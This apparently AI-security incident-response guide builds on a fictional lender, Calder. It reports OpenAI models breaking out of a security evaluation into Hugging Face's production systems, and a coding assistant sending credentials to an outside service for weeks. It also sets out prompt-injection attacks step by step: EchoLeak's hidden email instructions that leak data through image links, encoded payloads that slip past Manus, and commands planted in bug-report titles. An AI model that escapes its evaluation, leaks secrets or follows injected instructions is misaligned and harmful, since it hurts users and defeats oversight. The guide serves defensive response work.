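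In March, customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the whole program, escaped the attack. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* repeats the company's explanation that the image used fixed versions of its dependencies. On 21 October, attackers compromised the release system again and this time published version 1.107.0 as a Docker image as well as on PyPI, *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reported the same day. Earlier versions were safe, so customers who had fixed their image to one of those instead of requesting the latest had nothing to repair.

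Some alerts about compromised packages turn out not to apply. On 11 May, researchers found malicious versions of more than 170 packages, including one from the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM connects to Mistral's models but doesn't install that package, so it could rule out being affected, according to another *Security Update* (2026). When Calder checks its bill of materials for a package, it has to include indirect dependencies, because FutureSearch got LiteLLM through one.

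### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a site where people share models and data sets. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's production systems during a security evaluation, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to the timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

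Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that a system that uses language models to sort security alerts detected the break-in by connecting several signals. Rob T. Lee, writing for the training company SANS, adds that each early probe was too weak to be escalated on its own. Lee co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of security chiefs reviewed.

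Hugging Face's detection worked, but it may have come late. The attacker spread through several internal clusters over a weekend, and the company says it detected the intrusion earlier in the week of 16 July. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend cover had been weak. The disclosure doesn't include clock times for the first alert or for containment, so it can't be used as a benchmark for response times.

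Hugging Face closed the route used in the attack, removed the attacker's access and revoked the affected credentials. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution. According to Lee, it did the first part of this work before OpenAI made contact. Forlini, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's staff began to see signs of the escape only on the weekend of 18 July. Hugging Face therefore contained the attack without knowing who was behind it.

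The responders rebuilt about a third of the infrastructure from clean images. Lee explains that the attack had left code from the evaluation all over the systems, and that the team couldn't tell it from real rootkits (malware that hides deep inside an operating system). He argues that rebuilding is better than reconstructing the attack path from evidence that may be false. He is probably right for most servers. If Calder can rebuild a server in an hour but an analyst needs a day to decide whether it is clean, Calder should rebuild every server in doubt and keep copies of the old ones for later study.

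Hugging Face also verified its container images and published packages, because rebuilding from a compromised image could reinstall the attacker's software on every server. It found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or data sets.

Hugging Face used language models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and work out what had happened, which it says took hours instead of the usual days. The team first tried commercial models, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a responder from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the credentials in it inside the company. Calder's backup tool for refusals should therefore be a model it can run on a separate machine of its own.

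Lee also recommends planting fake credentials and systems, because an automated attacker can't easily tell them from real ones. There is no reason for a legitimate program to use a fake key, so an attempt to use one is among the few signals reliable enough to trigger automatic isolation. Calder could put a fake key on each server at almost no cost.

### Keeping a service running

During a rebuild, the company has to choose between a full shutdown, reduced features, an alternative model and manual work. The choice depends partly on which part of the pipeline the attacker controls.

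| Option | What customers keep | Suits | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | A fixed page with essential information | An intruder in the gateway or orchestration | People depend on the service hour by hour |
| Reduced features | Answers, but not actions such as changing a payment date | A compromised tool or document source | The intruder controls the part that enforces the limits |
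| Alternative model | Nearly everything | A swapped model file or a compromised server | Both models share the compromised part |
| Manual work | Help with urgent cases | Decisions too important to leave to a suspect system | There are too many requests or too few trained staff |

Switching to an alternative model is the most attractive option and the easiest to get wrong. Calder's older model sits behind the same gateway as the current one, so switching to it would not help against an intruder there. An outside provider's model is more independent only if requests bypass the compromised gateway. Using an outside model also means sending borrowers' questions to another company, which the lawyer should approve in advance.

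Manual work can cover only a small part of the demand. If 20 clerks came in at night and each handled 12 conversations an hour, they could answer 240 of the 18,000 requests, or 1.3%. Calder would have to decide which customers to serve first, perhaps those with a payment due that day, and show everyone else the fixed page.

Power grids and hospitals can't shut down for a night the way a lender's chat can. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) reviews the risks of advanced AI in critical infrastructure. It finds that research on AI security often assumes offline evaluation and controlled test environments, while operators have old equipment, suppliers' systems they can't inspect and few opportunities for testing. It argues that existing frameworks give these operators little guidance on staying in operation.

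One example is an electricity company that uses an AI assistant to diagnose faults. An attacker alters one of the assistant's sources of information, and the assistant recommends a switching action that looks reasonable but is unsafe. An operator under time pressure might carry it out. The company has to keep the grid running, but it can shut off the assistant if operators can still diagnose faults without it.

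Thapa and colleagues describe a design they call bounded deployment, in which the AI system has narrow permissions and limited connections, people approve its important actions, and the operator can return to an earlier version. They also want operators to assess the time from detection to containment, which is harder to keep short when every containment measure could interrupt an essential service. Harry Thomas of Frenos, a security company for industrial systems, told SC Media that engineers, operations staff and safety teams should agree on safe containment actions before an incident. Otherwise, responders have to work out during the attack which machines they can safely disconnect.

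Some services can't run without the AI component, such as an emergency line that relies on it to translate calls. In that case, the team can keep the suspect system running under restrictions while it builds a clean one. The team would block every outgoing connection that the service doesn't need, remove the system's ability to take actions, and have a person check the output where time allows. The translations might still be wrong, so the manager in charge should explicitly accept the remaining risk and set a deadline for switching to the clean system.

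Thapa and colleagues warn that one compromised component can affect many otherwise independent organisations at once. If three neighbouring hospitals use triage software from the same supplier and it is compromised, none can count on sending patients to the others. Manual work may be the only fallback, and it depends on staff who still know how to do it. After two years with an AI assistant, a control room may have few people who can diagnose faults as quickly as before, so operators should schedule regular shifts without the assistant.

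## Responding to attacks through chat and API interfaces

An attacker can harm Calder's customers without touching its documents, training data or servers. He can type a message that makes the chat change somebody's repayment date, hide instructions in a PDF that a customer later uploads, or use a key that a business partner has leaked. The model file still matches its manifest in all these cases, so most of the evidence is in the conversations and the gateway's logs.

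The table covers four attacks. Prompt injection has two rows because the person in the session can be either the attacker or the victim.

| Attack | Signals | First containment step | Scoping question | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection typed by a user | A tool call that doesn't fit the question; an answer that repeats the system prompt | Disable the tool and suspend the session | What did the model do, and in which other sessions? | Blocking one phrase |
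| Prompt injection hidden in content | The same odd link or action in unrelated customers' sessions | Disable the tool or link and withdraw the content | Whose sessions read the content? | Suspending the victim |
| Model extraction | Many accounts with similar prompts on a narrow subject | Put the linked accounts under one shared limit | Which accounts belong together, and what did they collect? | Banning accounts one by one |
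| Stolen or abused API key | New addresses, hours, models or subjects; a jump in cost | Revoke the key, then try to use it | What could the key reach, and since when? | Trusting the management page |
| Extraction of private data | Personal details that don't belong to the customer in the session | Block such details at the gateway and cut off their source | Are the details real, and who else received them? | Assuming that the model made them up |

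### Prompt injection and CoSAI's playbook

CoSAI's sample playbook for prompt injection begins with a program that scans users' messages, documents retrieved by search, and the configuration of AI agents for "known adversarial templates". If the program finds no match, the playbook ends. Otherwise, the next step depends on where the matching text came from.

- If a user typed it, the workflow suspends the session and asks a person to review the prompt history.
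- If it was in a retrieved document, the workflow re-scores the document, which means checking it more strictly and then lowering its rank in searches or removing content.
- If it was in an agent's configuration, the workflow takes the agent offline and starts a security review.

Each branch then alerts the security operations centre, logs the incident and ends.

Template matching catches attackers who reuse old attacks, but a new disguise can defeat it. Salt Labs researchers tested Manus, an AI agent connected to Gmail. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, Manus recognised plain instructions hidden in an email and told its owner. The researchers then disguised a harmless test program in an unusual encoding. Manus decoded and ran it, and the owner received a warning only afterwards. A patch has since blocked that method.

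Elsewhere in its framework, CoSAI recommends classifiers based on language models and checks for text with a similar meaning, which should catch more rewordings. But these methods also examine only the text, and under the playbook a missed detection still ends the response. Calder should also start a response when the customer's question doesn't explain a tool call, when an answer links to an unknown address, or when a customer or researcher reports a problem.

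The three branches also leave gaps. Suspending a session barely slows an attacker who can open another. If the attack came from a PDF that a customer got from someone else, suspension locks out the victim while the PDF stays in circulation. A re-scored document may stay in the store, where a differently worded question can retrieve it again. Taking an agent offline may leave its credentials active or its earlier changes in place. The workflow also follows only one branch, but an attack can start in a document and then alter an agent's configuration.

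The playbook's largest gap is that it ends at the log entry, with no step for finding the customers affected. Suppose a help note with hidden instructions turns up in one of every 500 requests at Calder, and the scan finds it after six hours. By then, the note has been included in about 1,000 conversations. If the instructions worked one time in ten, about 100 customers received a harmful answer or had something changed on their account. CoSAI's forensic guidance includes suitable questions, such as whether the attack got past the guardrails and whether the answers contained sensitive information, but the playbook doesn't refer to them.

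In Calder's version, the engineer first disables the tool or blocks the kind of link that did the harm. She does this for all customers, because it works however the attacker words the next attempt. She then saves the conversations and the content, removes the injected text from wherever it entered, and lists every session in which the model read it. After that, the team reverses what changes it can, corrects false answers, and tests the repair.

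### EchoLeak, 2025

In some prompt injection attacks, the victim's response team can see almost nothing. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs. The company Aim Security discovered it, and Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed it from public sources in *EchoLeak*.

An attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its search could fetch the email along with internal files. Hidden instructions in the email made Copilot put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's program loaded the image without a click, and the request carried the details to the attacker.

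Three defences failed to stop the attack on Copilot. A classifier for prompt injection missed the email because its wording seemed to address a human reader. A filter for outside links didn't recognise one way of writing them. A rule against loading images from unknown sites allowed a Microsoft service that could fetch the attacker's address for Copilot.

The employee would have seen at most a broken image. The email contained an instruction not to mention the email, so Copilot's answer gave no hint of where its instructions came from. The first outgoing connection went to a Microsoft address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. The data left from the provider's servers, so the victim's browser and company monitoring could have contained no trace of the theft.

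Customers couldn't repair the flaw themselves. Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June, saying that customers didn't need to do anything and that it knew of no real attacks. A worried customer could have identified possible victims by searching its mailboxes for similar emails and listing the recipients who had used Copilot since receiving them. Confirming a theft would probably have required Microsoft's records of outgoing requests.

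Reddy and Gujral compare eight defences with the steps of the attack. Four should stop the final automatic leak: a list of permitted web addresses, strict rules on what the program may load, a controlled relay for images, and human approval. Separating trusted from untrusted text in the prompt should hinder the injection but wouldn't stop the leak by itself. This supports Calder's plan to close the exits first, although Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments.

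After that fix, in June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a chain of three other Copilot bugs that could have let an attacker steal emails and files after a user clicked one link. The Next Web (2026) notes that ordinary link filters were unlikely to flag the link because it led to a genuine microsoft.com address. A company that uses such an assistant should know how to disconnect it from outside email quickly, because the vendor may take months to fix a flaw.

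### Cline, 2026

Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, failed in its response to a prompt injection flaw because of an ordinary detail. In December 2025, its developers set up an AI agent to sort bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run commands. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) explains that an attacker could therefore put instructions in a report's title and have the agent run their code. The agent's workflow shared stored files with the nightly build, which had access to the keys for publishing Cline's software.

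Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. Cline didn't act until he made it public 39 days later. It then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys, but somebody deleted the wrong key for npm, the public registry that distributes Cline's command-line tool. The team checked npm's management page, which showed no active keys because the page didn't list the exposed one.

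Eight days later, on 17 February, somebody used the surviving key to publish a version of the tool that also installed another program, OpenClaw. That version was available for about eight hours. OpenClaw is a legitimate program and Cline found no malicious code, so the harm was small, but whoever held the key could have published malicious code instead. The Hacker News (2026) puts the end of the exposure at 11:30 a.m. Pacific time, seven minutes later than Cline's account, and a team checking its machines should use the later time.

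Cline scoped the incident well. It audited every release on its four distribution channels back to 21 December, the day the vulnerable agent went live, instead of starting from the first known misuse. For npm, it compared each published file with the source code. Cline now publishes with short-lived credentials and requires staff to test a revoked credential directly to confirm that it no longer works.

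A better template scan wouldn't have shortened the 39 days, because the warning was already in Cline's reporting channel. Calder needs a named person who reads reports from outsiders every day, and a rule that the team starts the playbook when it receives a credible report, without waiting for an alert.

### Stolen and abused keys

A stolen API key often gives access to more than a model. In AWS's example of leaked credentials, the attacker requests access to models that the application doesn't use, removes the application's guardrails and uploads false information to its knowledge base. The application also has full access to an email service, so the attacker could send spam in the names of the application's users. An engineer who looked only at the number of model calls would miss most of this.

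When an API key may have leaked, the responder should first identify it by its fingerprint, because several keys may have similar names. The responder then revokes the key, cancels any temporary credentials issued from it, and sends a harmless request with the old key to confirm that the service refuses it. The next step is to list everything the key allowed and check each item for misuse since the day the key may have leaked. Finally, the responder restores any settings the attacker changed and finds out how the key leaked, since the replacement could leak in the same way.

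An AI assistant can expose credentials repeatedly over several weeks. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* reports a case found by NordLayer, a security vendor. A quality engineer asked an AI coding assistant to examine software changes, which required one access token. The assistant read the whole file containing the token, which also held production passwords and credentials for two other systems, and sent it all to an outside AI service in 10 sessions over three weeks. There was no attacker, but a careful team would still replace every credential in the file and search for misuse since the first session. It would also move the credentials out of the assistant's reach before issuing new ones.

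Revoking a partner's key can cut off honest customers. Suppose a price-comparison site normally sends Calder 5,000 requests a day, and Calder starts receiving 5,000 an hour under the site's key from unfamiliar IP addresses. Calder can immediately restrict the key to the site's usual addresses, issue a replacement, and revoke the old key once the site has switched. If an attacker may be inside the site's network, or the key can change loan records, Calder should revoke it immediately and accept the outage.

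Sometimes the partner itself is abusing the key, perhaps by reselling access. Replacing the key would not stop the abuse, so Calder has to restrict or end the partner's access.

### Model extraction through thousands of accounts

One form of model extraction is distillation, training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of doing it to its Claude models without permission. The post reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek.

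Later figures are larger. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports that Moonshot used 5,380 accounts and relayed nearly 300,000 requests in one ten-day period.

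These figures and attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and uses the case to argue for export controls on chips. Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic* reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax didn't respond to CNBC. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, makes the same accusation against these four companies and two others.

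An attacker can get around a per-account limit by using more accounts. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign averaged about 850 exchanges per account a day. A limit of 200 would have cut the daily total from 3 million to 700,000, but the operators could have restored it by increasing their accounts from 3,500 to 15,000. This was feasible, because Anthropic had already seen one proxy network run more than 20,000 accounts at once. Moonshot's campaign averaged fewer than six requests per account a day. If Calder's 2 million daily requests come from 400,000 customers, the average customer sends five, so a limit low enough to stop such a campaign would also block many ordinary customers.

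Each prompt could look harmless on its own, so the team has to look for accounts that behave as a group. Anthropic found accounts with identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and matched some request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times and targeted the same narrow ability. Detection can still fail when the questions come from real users. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded their own customers' live conversations, and the wording of such prompts may not look like extraction.

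Honest heavy users can match the same signals. For example, a debt charity's 60 advisers might ask Calder's chat about repayment plans all day, using similar wording and sharing an office network and a billing account. If Calder's rule caught 90% of 5,000 fraudulent accounts and wrongly flagged 0.5% of its 400,000 honest customers, it would block 4,500 fraudulent accounts and 2,000 honest ones. Nearly a third of those locked out would be honest customers, some with a payment due that day.

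A shared limit is a better first step than a ban. It slows the whole group, and Calder can lift it quickly for a charity that proves who it is. Anthropic also strengthened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most. Such checks also burden honest students and researchers, so a company should offer them a quick way to reach a person.

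Banning accounts one at a time shows the attacker which ones the team has noticed. NSA, CISA and FBI say that the accused companies automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one, and test the quality of answers to detect countermeasures. The team should list the linked accounts, then act on all of them together and warn the cloud platforms and resellers involved. It has to do this quickly, since each extra day at the peak of the Alibaba campaign would have let the attacker collect another 3 million answers. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CNBC that stopping the practice completely is very hard but slowing it is worthwhile.

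Calder is a less attractive target because anyone can download its base model. If it investigates such a campaign, it should restrict access to the logs, because they may contain credentials. The Free Press Journal reports that the traffic DeepSeek relayed to Anthropic included working credentials for a Russian government database, which their owner presumably did not mean to share.

### Extraction of private data

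When Calder's chat gives a customer somebody else's account number, the application may have fetched another customer's record, or the model may have made the number up. The model may also have memorised the number during training. An attacker can then extract it with repeated questions, an attack CoSAI calls model inversion.

The engineer can tell these apart by searching for the number, first in the documents and tool results logged for that conversation. If the number is there, the chat had access to something it shouldn't have, and she removes that permission. If it isn't, she searches the saved training sets. A match there suggests memorisation, so Calder rolls the model back and retrains it without those transcripts, much as it would after poisoning. Until she has an answer, the gateway should block any account number that doesn't belong to the customer in the session or to Calder.

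If neither search finds the number, she should still compare it with the customer records before concluding that the model made it up. If Calder has 500,000 customers with ten-digit account numbers, a random ten-digit number has a one in 20,000 chance of matching a real one. If an attacker collected 200 numbers and three belong to customers, coincidence is a very poor explanation. Chance matches are more common if all valid numbers start with the same digits, because the model will have learned that pattern.

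The team should search every stored answer, not just the attacker's conversations, for details that don't match the session's customer. The weakness he exploited may have been giving other people's details to ordinary customers for weeks, and those customers may not have noticed or complained. The wider search gives a much better count of the people affected.

AWS advises keeping private data in a separate account that a generative AI application can't reach unless the application's purpose requires access. Calder's chat needs the logged-in customer's loan record, so the loan system should check whose session the request came from and return only that customer's data, even if the model's request contains a different account number.

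### Testing a repair when answers vary

After a repair, somebody has to try the attack again, and one failed attempt proves little because the model's answers vary. Suppose the attack succeeds in a fraction p of attempts. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. If none succeeds, the team can find the highest success rate that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time by setting this expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p:

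p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. The last column of the table shows the probability that an attacker would succeed at least once in 100 tries if the true rate equaled this bound.

| Attempts, none successful | 95% upper bound | Chance of a success in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
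| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

With a bound of 1%, an attacker could still usually succeed within 100 tries. For a harmless prank, 300 test attempts may be enough. For an attack that can change a loan record, Calder should run several thousand, which takes only a few minutes at its normal rate. The formula applies only if every attempt fails. One success in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6% and, more importantly, shows that the repair is incomplete.

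Each attempt has to be independent, so it needs a new session with no memory of earlier ones. The team also has to switch off cached answers, or it may count one answer 300 times. As with any replay, the setup should match production, including the temperature (the setting for randomness). CoSAI lists lowering the temperature among its containment measures, but if the harmful answer is the most likely one, this could make the model give it more consistently.

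As with a backdoor test, the team should also run the attack on the unrepaired configuration and send ordinary requests to the repaired one. If the service receives two million ordinary requests a day, a filter that stops every attack but also blocks 1% of ordinary requests would block 20,000 of them daily.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but an adaptive attacker reads each refusal and changes the next message. Salt Labs' researchers did this with Manus, trying several disguises until one worked. If Manus's developers had tested 300 copies of the plain email and seen no success, they could have claimed an upper bound of 1% on the success rate, and the disguised version would still have worked. Testing 300 different wordings would be broader, but the bound would then apply to the average success rate across those wordings, not to the most effective wording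 an attacker might find.

Repairs outside the model are easier to verify. If Calder removes the chat's permission to change repayment dates, a tester can send a date change request directly to the loan system and check that the system rejects it. The result doesn't depend on sampling or wording, so the tester needs only one test for each route to the loan system, repeated whenever someone changes the permissions. Calder should prefer this kind of repair wherever it can do without the function, and use the statistical test for behaviour that only the model can control.

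### What the team can't undo

The team can revoke keys, end sessions and withdraw tool permissions within minutes, and reverse all of these steps if the alarm was false. But it can undo only some of what an attacker has already done. For example, Calder can restore a repayment date from the change log, but it can't unsend an email and may not recover a payment.

Calder can't recall disclosed data. It can make some of the data less useful by issuing a new account number or password, but a customer can't replace her date of birth or her medical history. If the attacker promises to delete his copy, Calder has no way to check whether he did.

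The victim also cannot take back copied abilities. Banning the accounts stops further collection, but the other company keeps the answers and any model it trained on them. Even releasing a better model gives the victim only a brief lead. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

When several alerts arrive together, the on-call engineer should start with the attack causing harm that Calder can't undo. Suppose the chat is revealing one customer record a minute while someone uses a stolen key to read public help notes. She should stop the chat leak first, even though revoking the key is quicker, because if it takes ten minutes to revoke the key and test the change, the chat will expose ten more customers' records in that time.

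## Tabletop exercises and notification decisions

In any of these attacks, the response team has to make decisions with incomplete facts, such as whether to shut down the chat interface when an attack is only suspected, or when to warn customers. The cheapest way to practise these decisions is a tabletop exercise, in which a facilitator talks the team through an invented incident.

### What a discussion can test

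A tabletop exercise works well for testing authority, escalation, communication and legal judgement, because a conversation is enough to expose most failures in these areas. If Calder's deputy commander says he would close the chat and the service owner replies that he isn't allowed to, the exercise has found a fault. It can also reveal that a support clerk doesn't know where to send a worrying complaint, or that a lawyer takes "the model is clean" as a guarantee when the engineer only meant that a scan found nothing.

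A tabletop exercise can't show whether a rollback works. In the rollback drill described earlier, a missing package stretched a one-hour job to 95 minutes. In a discussion, the engineer would have said the job takes an hour, and everyone would have moved on. The team also can't learn whether the logs contain what the analyst expects, or whether the team would have noticed the attack, since everyone in the room knows an incident is coming. An observer should therefore write down every unchecked claim about a tool or a time and give the list to whoever plans the drills.

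### CISA's exercises and playbook

CISA ran two tabletop exercises on AI security in 2024 through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with private companies. The first was a four-hour exercise on 13 June at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, with more than 50 AI experts, according to CISA. They came from AI developers such as OpenAI, cloud and chip companies such as Amazon Web Services and NVIDIA, security firms such as HiddenLayer and Palo Alto Networks, and government bodies including the FBI, the NSA and the Department of Defense.

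CISA's AI tabletop exercise with government and industry had three modules. Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) describes a scenario in which hackers got around an AI agent that an organisation had customised to defend its email system. The organisers kept some of the government participants out of part of the exercise, presumably so that the others had to decide when to inform them. CISA didn't disclose the scenario at the time but has since published it on its page for the exercise series.

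Scale AI hosted the second exercise in September. CISA used it to test a draft playbook with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their systems, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The page gives a scenario only for the first exercise. About 150 specialists in total took part in the two exercises.

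CISA has said little about the results. Clayton Romans, the JCDC's associate director, said in Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) that the first exercise helped the agency work out whom to contact at private companies, and helped the companies work out whom to contact in government. He told CyberScoop that the work also included agreeing on a vocabulary with companies new to the field. A discussion exercise could plausibly produce both gains. But CISA doesn't appear to have published how long decisions took, which notifications participants missed, or whether the second group did better than the first. It does release such findings for some exercises, and *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) is its after-action report on one from the same period.

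josephtlucas, apparently a participant, is more critical in the blog post *Thoughts*, though he praises how CISA ran the exercise. He argues that "information sharing" is too broad a problem to solve. A cloud provider, a security vendor and the Department of Justice hold different data and face different risks, and a single sharing group may include a company's customers, suppliers and competitors. Companies may already have enough channels but stay silent because the risk of sharing seems to outweigh the benefit. He also doubts that AI incidents need their own sharing structures, because those in finance or healthcare could adapt. An exercise at one company can avoid this breadth with a narrower question, such as what Calder would tell the publisher of its base model about poisoned transcripts and what it would want to know in return.

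The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, guides companies in voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and explains what CISA may do with that information. It is useful for deciding whether to share, but Calder still needs its own playbooks for containing an attack. Cisco, which took part in the exercises, says the second exercise made the playbook practical, but neither Cisco nor CISA has published evidence that anyone responded better because of it.

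CISA promised regular updates to the playbook, but no revised edition seems to have appeared by November 2026. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September* (2026) reports that the administration announced in February 2026 that it was working on a separate AI security collaboration framework, and that CISA has set up an information-sharing body called ANCHOR-CI. Calder should check the playbook's contact details before relying on them.

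### Designing an exercise

Planners should design a tabletop exercise around a suspected weakness. Howard Foard, who runs exercises at the consultancy Booz Allen, first asks clients why they want one, Hurley reports in the trade outlet IT Brew. Brian Donohue of the security company Daylight Security says many teams have no clear aim and end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons" without a measurable outcome.

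Exercise objectives need to be specific enough to measure, unlike "test our readiness for AI attacks." For Calder, one such objective is that someone with authority freezes model promotion within 15 minutes of the first fact that points to poisoning, without a hint from the facilitator. Another is that the lawyer names every regulator Calder must notify and the hour of each deadline. Two or three such objectives are enough for one session.

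The scenario should follow a path through the team's own system, with its real model versions, permissions and staff rota. At Calder, one path runs from the support chat through the cleaning job to the weekly training set. An engineer who won't be playing should check that every detail is possible, because players who spot an impossible one will argue about it instead of making a decision. CISA (2024) publishes a fill-in situation manual for financial companies, which can save some writing, but the team has to supply the facts about its own models.

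The facilitator reveals new facts in stages, and each should force a decision. Some should be ambiguous, and at least one should make a person or tool unavailable. For example, Betsy Soehren Jones of the consultancy West Monroe has told players that their chief information officer is stuck in an elevator. Foard warns that the systems a team uses to coordinate may be down during a real attack, so a facilitator could ban players from using the company's messaging software for ten minutes.

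An observer, who neither plays nor helps, records what happens against a checklist:

- At what minute did somebody first call this an incident, and who was it?
- Who claimed the authority to freeze promotion, and did anyone dispute it?
- Did the team save the evidence before changing anything?
- Which claims about tools or times did nobody check?
- When did the lawyer first speak, and did someone have to ask?
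- Which facts did one person know and fail to pass on?

A written list of the failures found in an exercise can hurt the company if customers later sue. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) suggests that outside counsel direct the exercise, which helps keep the findings confidential under attorney-client privilege. Privilege can make it harder to share the findings with the engineers who have to fix the failures, so the lawyer and the security manager should agree beforehand on what the engineers will receive.

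### Ninety minutes at Calder

The following scenario takes 75 minutes and leaves 15 for discussion. All its facts are invented. The eight players are a deputy commander, a support clerk and everyone from the table of roles except the data engineer, who checks the scenario beforehand. Only the facilitator and observer see the expected decisions.

1. Minutes 0–10: Tuesday, 3:40 p.m. A customer complains that she asked the chat how to settle her loan early and received a link to "confirm" the amount. The link doesn't lead to Calder's website, and its address contains her name and loan balance. She didn't open it. The clerk should pass this to the security analyst as a possible incident, and the analyst should save the conversation and start a timed log. Many teams treat such a complaint as a chatbot mistake and file a ticket for the engineers to read next week.

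2. Minutes 10–20: Tuesday, 4:30 p.m. The engineer has replayed the question 20 times and seen no link. The analyst has found three other customers who received one today, and the four conversations have no document in common. The commander should declare an incident, have the gateway block all links to outside websites, freeze promotion and pause the deletion of logs. The tempting mistake is to conclude from 20 clean replays that the fault has gone away.

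3. Minutes 20–35: Tuesday, 6 p.m. The facilitator announces that the commander is on a plane and silences that player. With document search switched off, the link has appeared in 2 of 400 replays, so the model's weights are now the main suspect. The service owner objects to any change before Friday, when many customers are paid. The deputy should move customers to the fallback model on his own authority. Teams often spend this stage debating whether it is really poisoning, although the same step is right either way.

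4. Minutes 35–45: Wednesday, 10 a.m. The source index links suspicious transcripts to 12 accounts, the earliest from six weeks ago. The engineer offers to delete them and retrain tonight. The team should copy the transcripts, training sets and models first, then ask how old the fallback is. It is four weeks old, so it may contain the same poison, and Calder has to go back further. Players tend to assume that an older model is a clean one.

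5. Minutes 45–65: Wednesday, 3 p.m. A wider search has found 40 customers, besides the one who complained, who received a link containing their details. Nobody can tell from Calder's logs who opened one. Six of the 40 live in Ireland, where Calder started lending this spring. The commander should have all 40 warned today through a channel other than the chat, while the lawyer lists the reporting duties and their deadlines. The wrong turn is to wait for proof that somebody opened a link.

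6. Minutes 65–75: Thursday, 9 a.m. Two analysts have opened the sealed logs, and the total has reached 90. A reporter asks whether hackers have taken over Calder's AI. Communications should confirm that some answers contained false links, explain what Calder has done for customers and say that the investigation continues. Under pressure, someone usually proposes "no customer data was affected", which nobody in the room knows to be true.

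If the team makes a mistake, the facilitator should let the team continue for a few minutes and then reveal a consequence, for instance that the transcripts they deleted were the only copy. Before the most senior person speaks in the final discussion, everyone should write down one decision they would change, because people tend to agree with her once she has spoken.

### Who must hear, and by when

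CoSAI names several reporting laws but gives no deadlines, and it advises readers to consult a lawyer. The table lists the main rules as of November 2026.

| Law | Who reports to whom | Deadline | What starts the clock | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | The organisation that controls the data, to the data protection authority; also to affected people if the risk to them is high | 72 hours for the authority, unless a risk to people is unlikely; "without undue delay" for the people | Becoming aware of a personal data breach | 25 May 2018 |
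| NIS2, Article 23 | Essential and important entities, to the national response team or authority | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month after that | Becoming aware of a significant incident | 18 October 2024, through national laws |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system, to the market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Becoming aware of a serious incident; the report is due at once when a link to the AI system is reasonably likely | In practice, 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
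| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | No fixed starting point | 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovering a critical safety incident | 1 January 2026 |
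| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developer, to the state | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred, in the governor's summary; a reasonable belief was enough in the bill first passed | 1 January 2027 |
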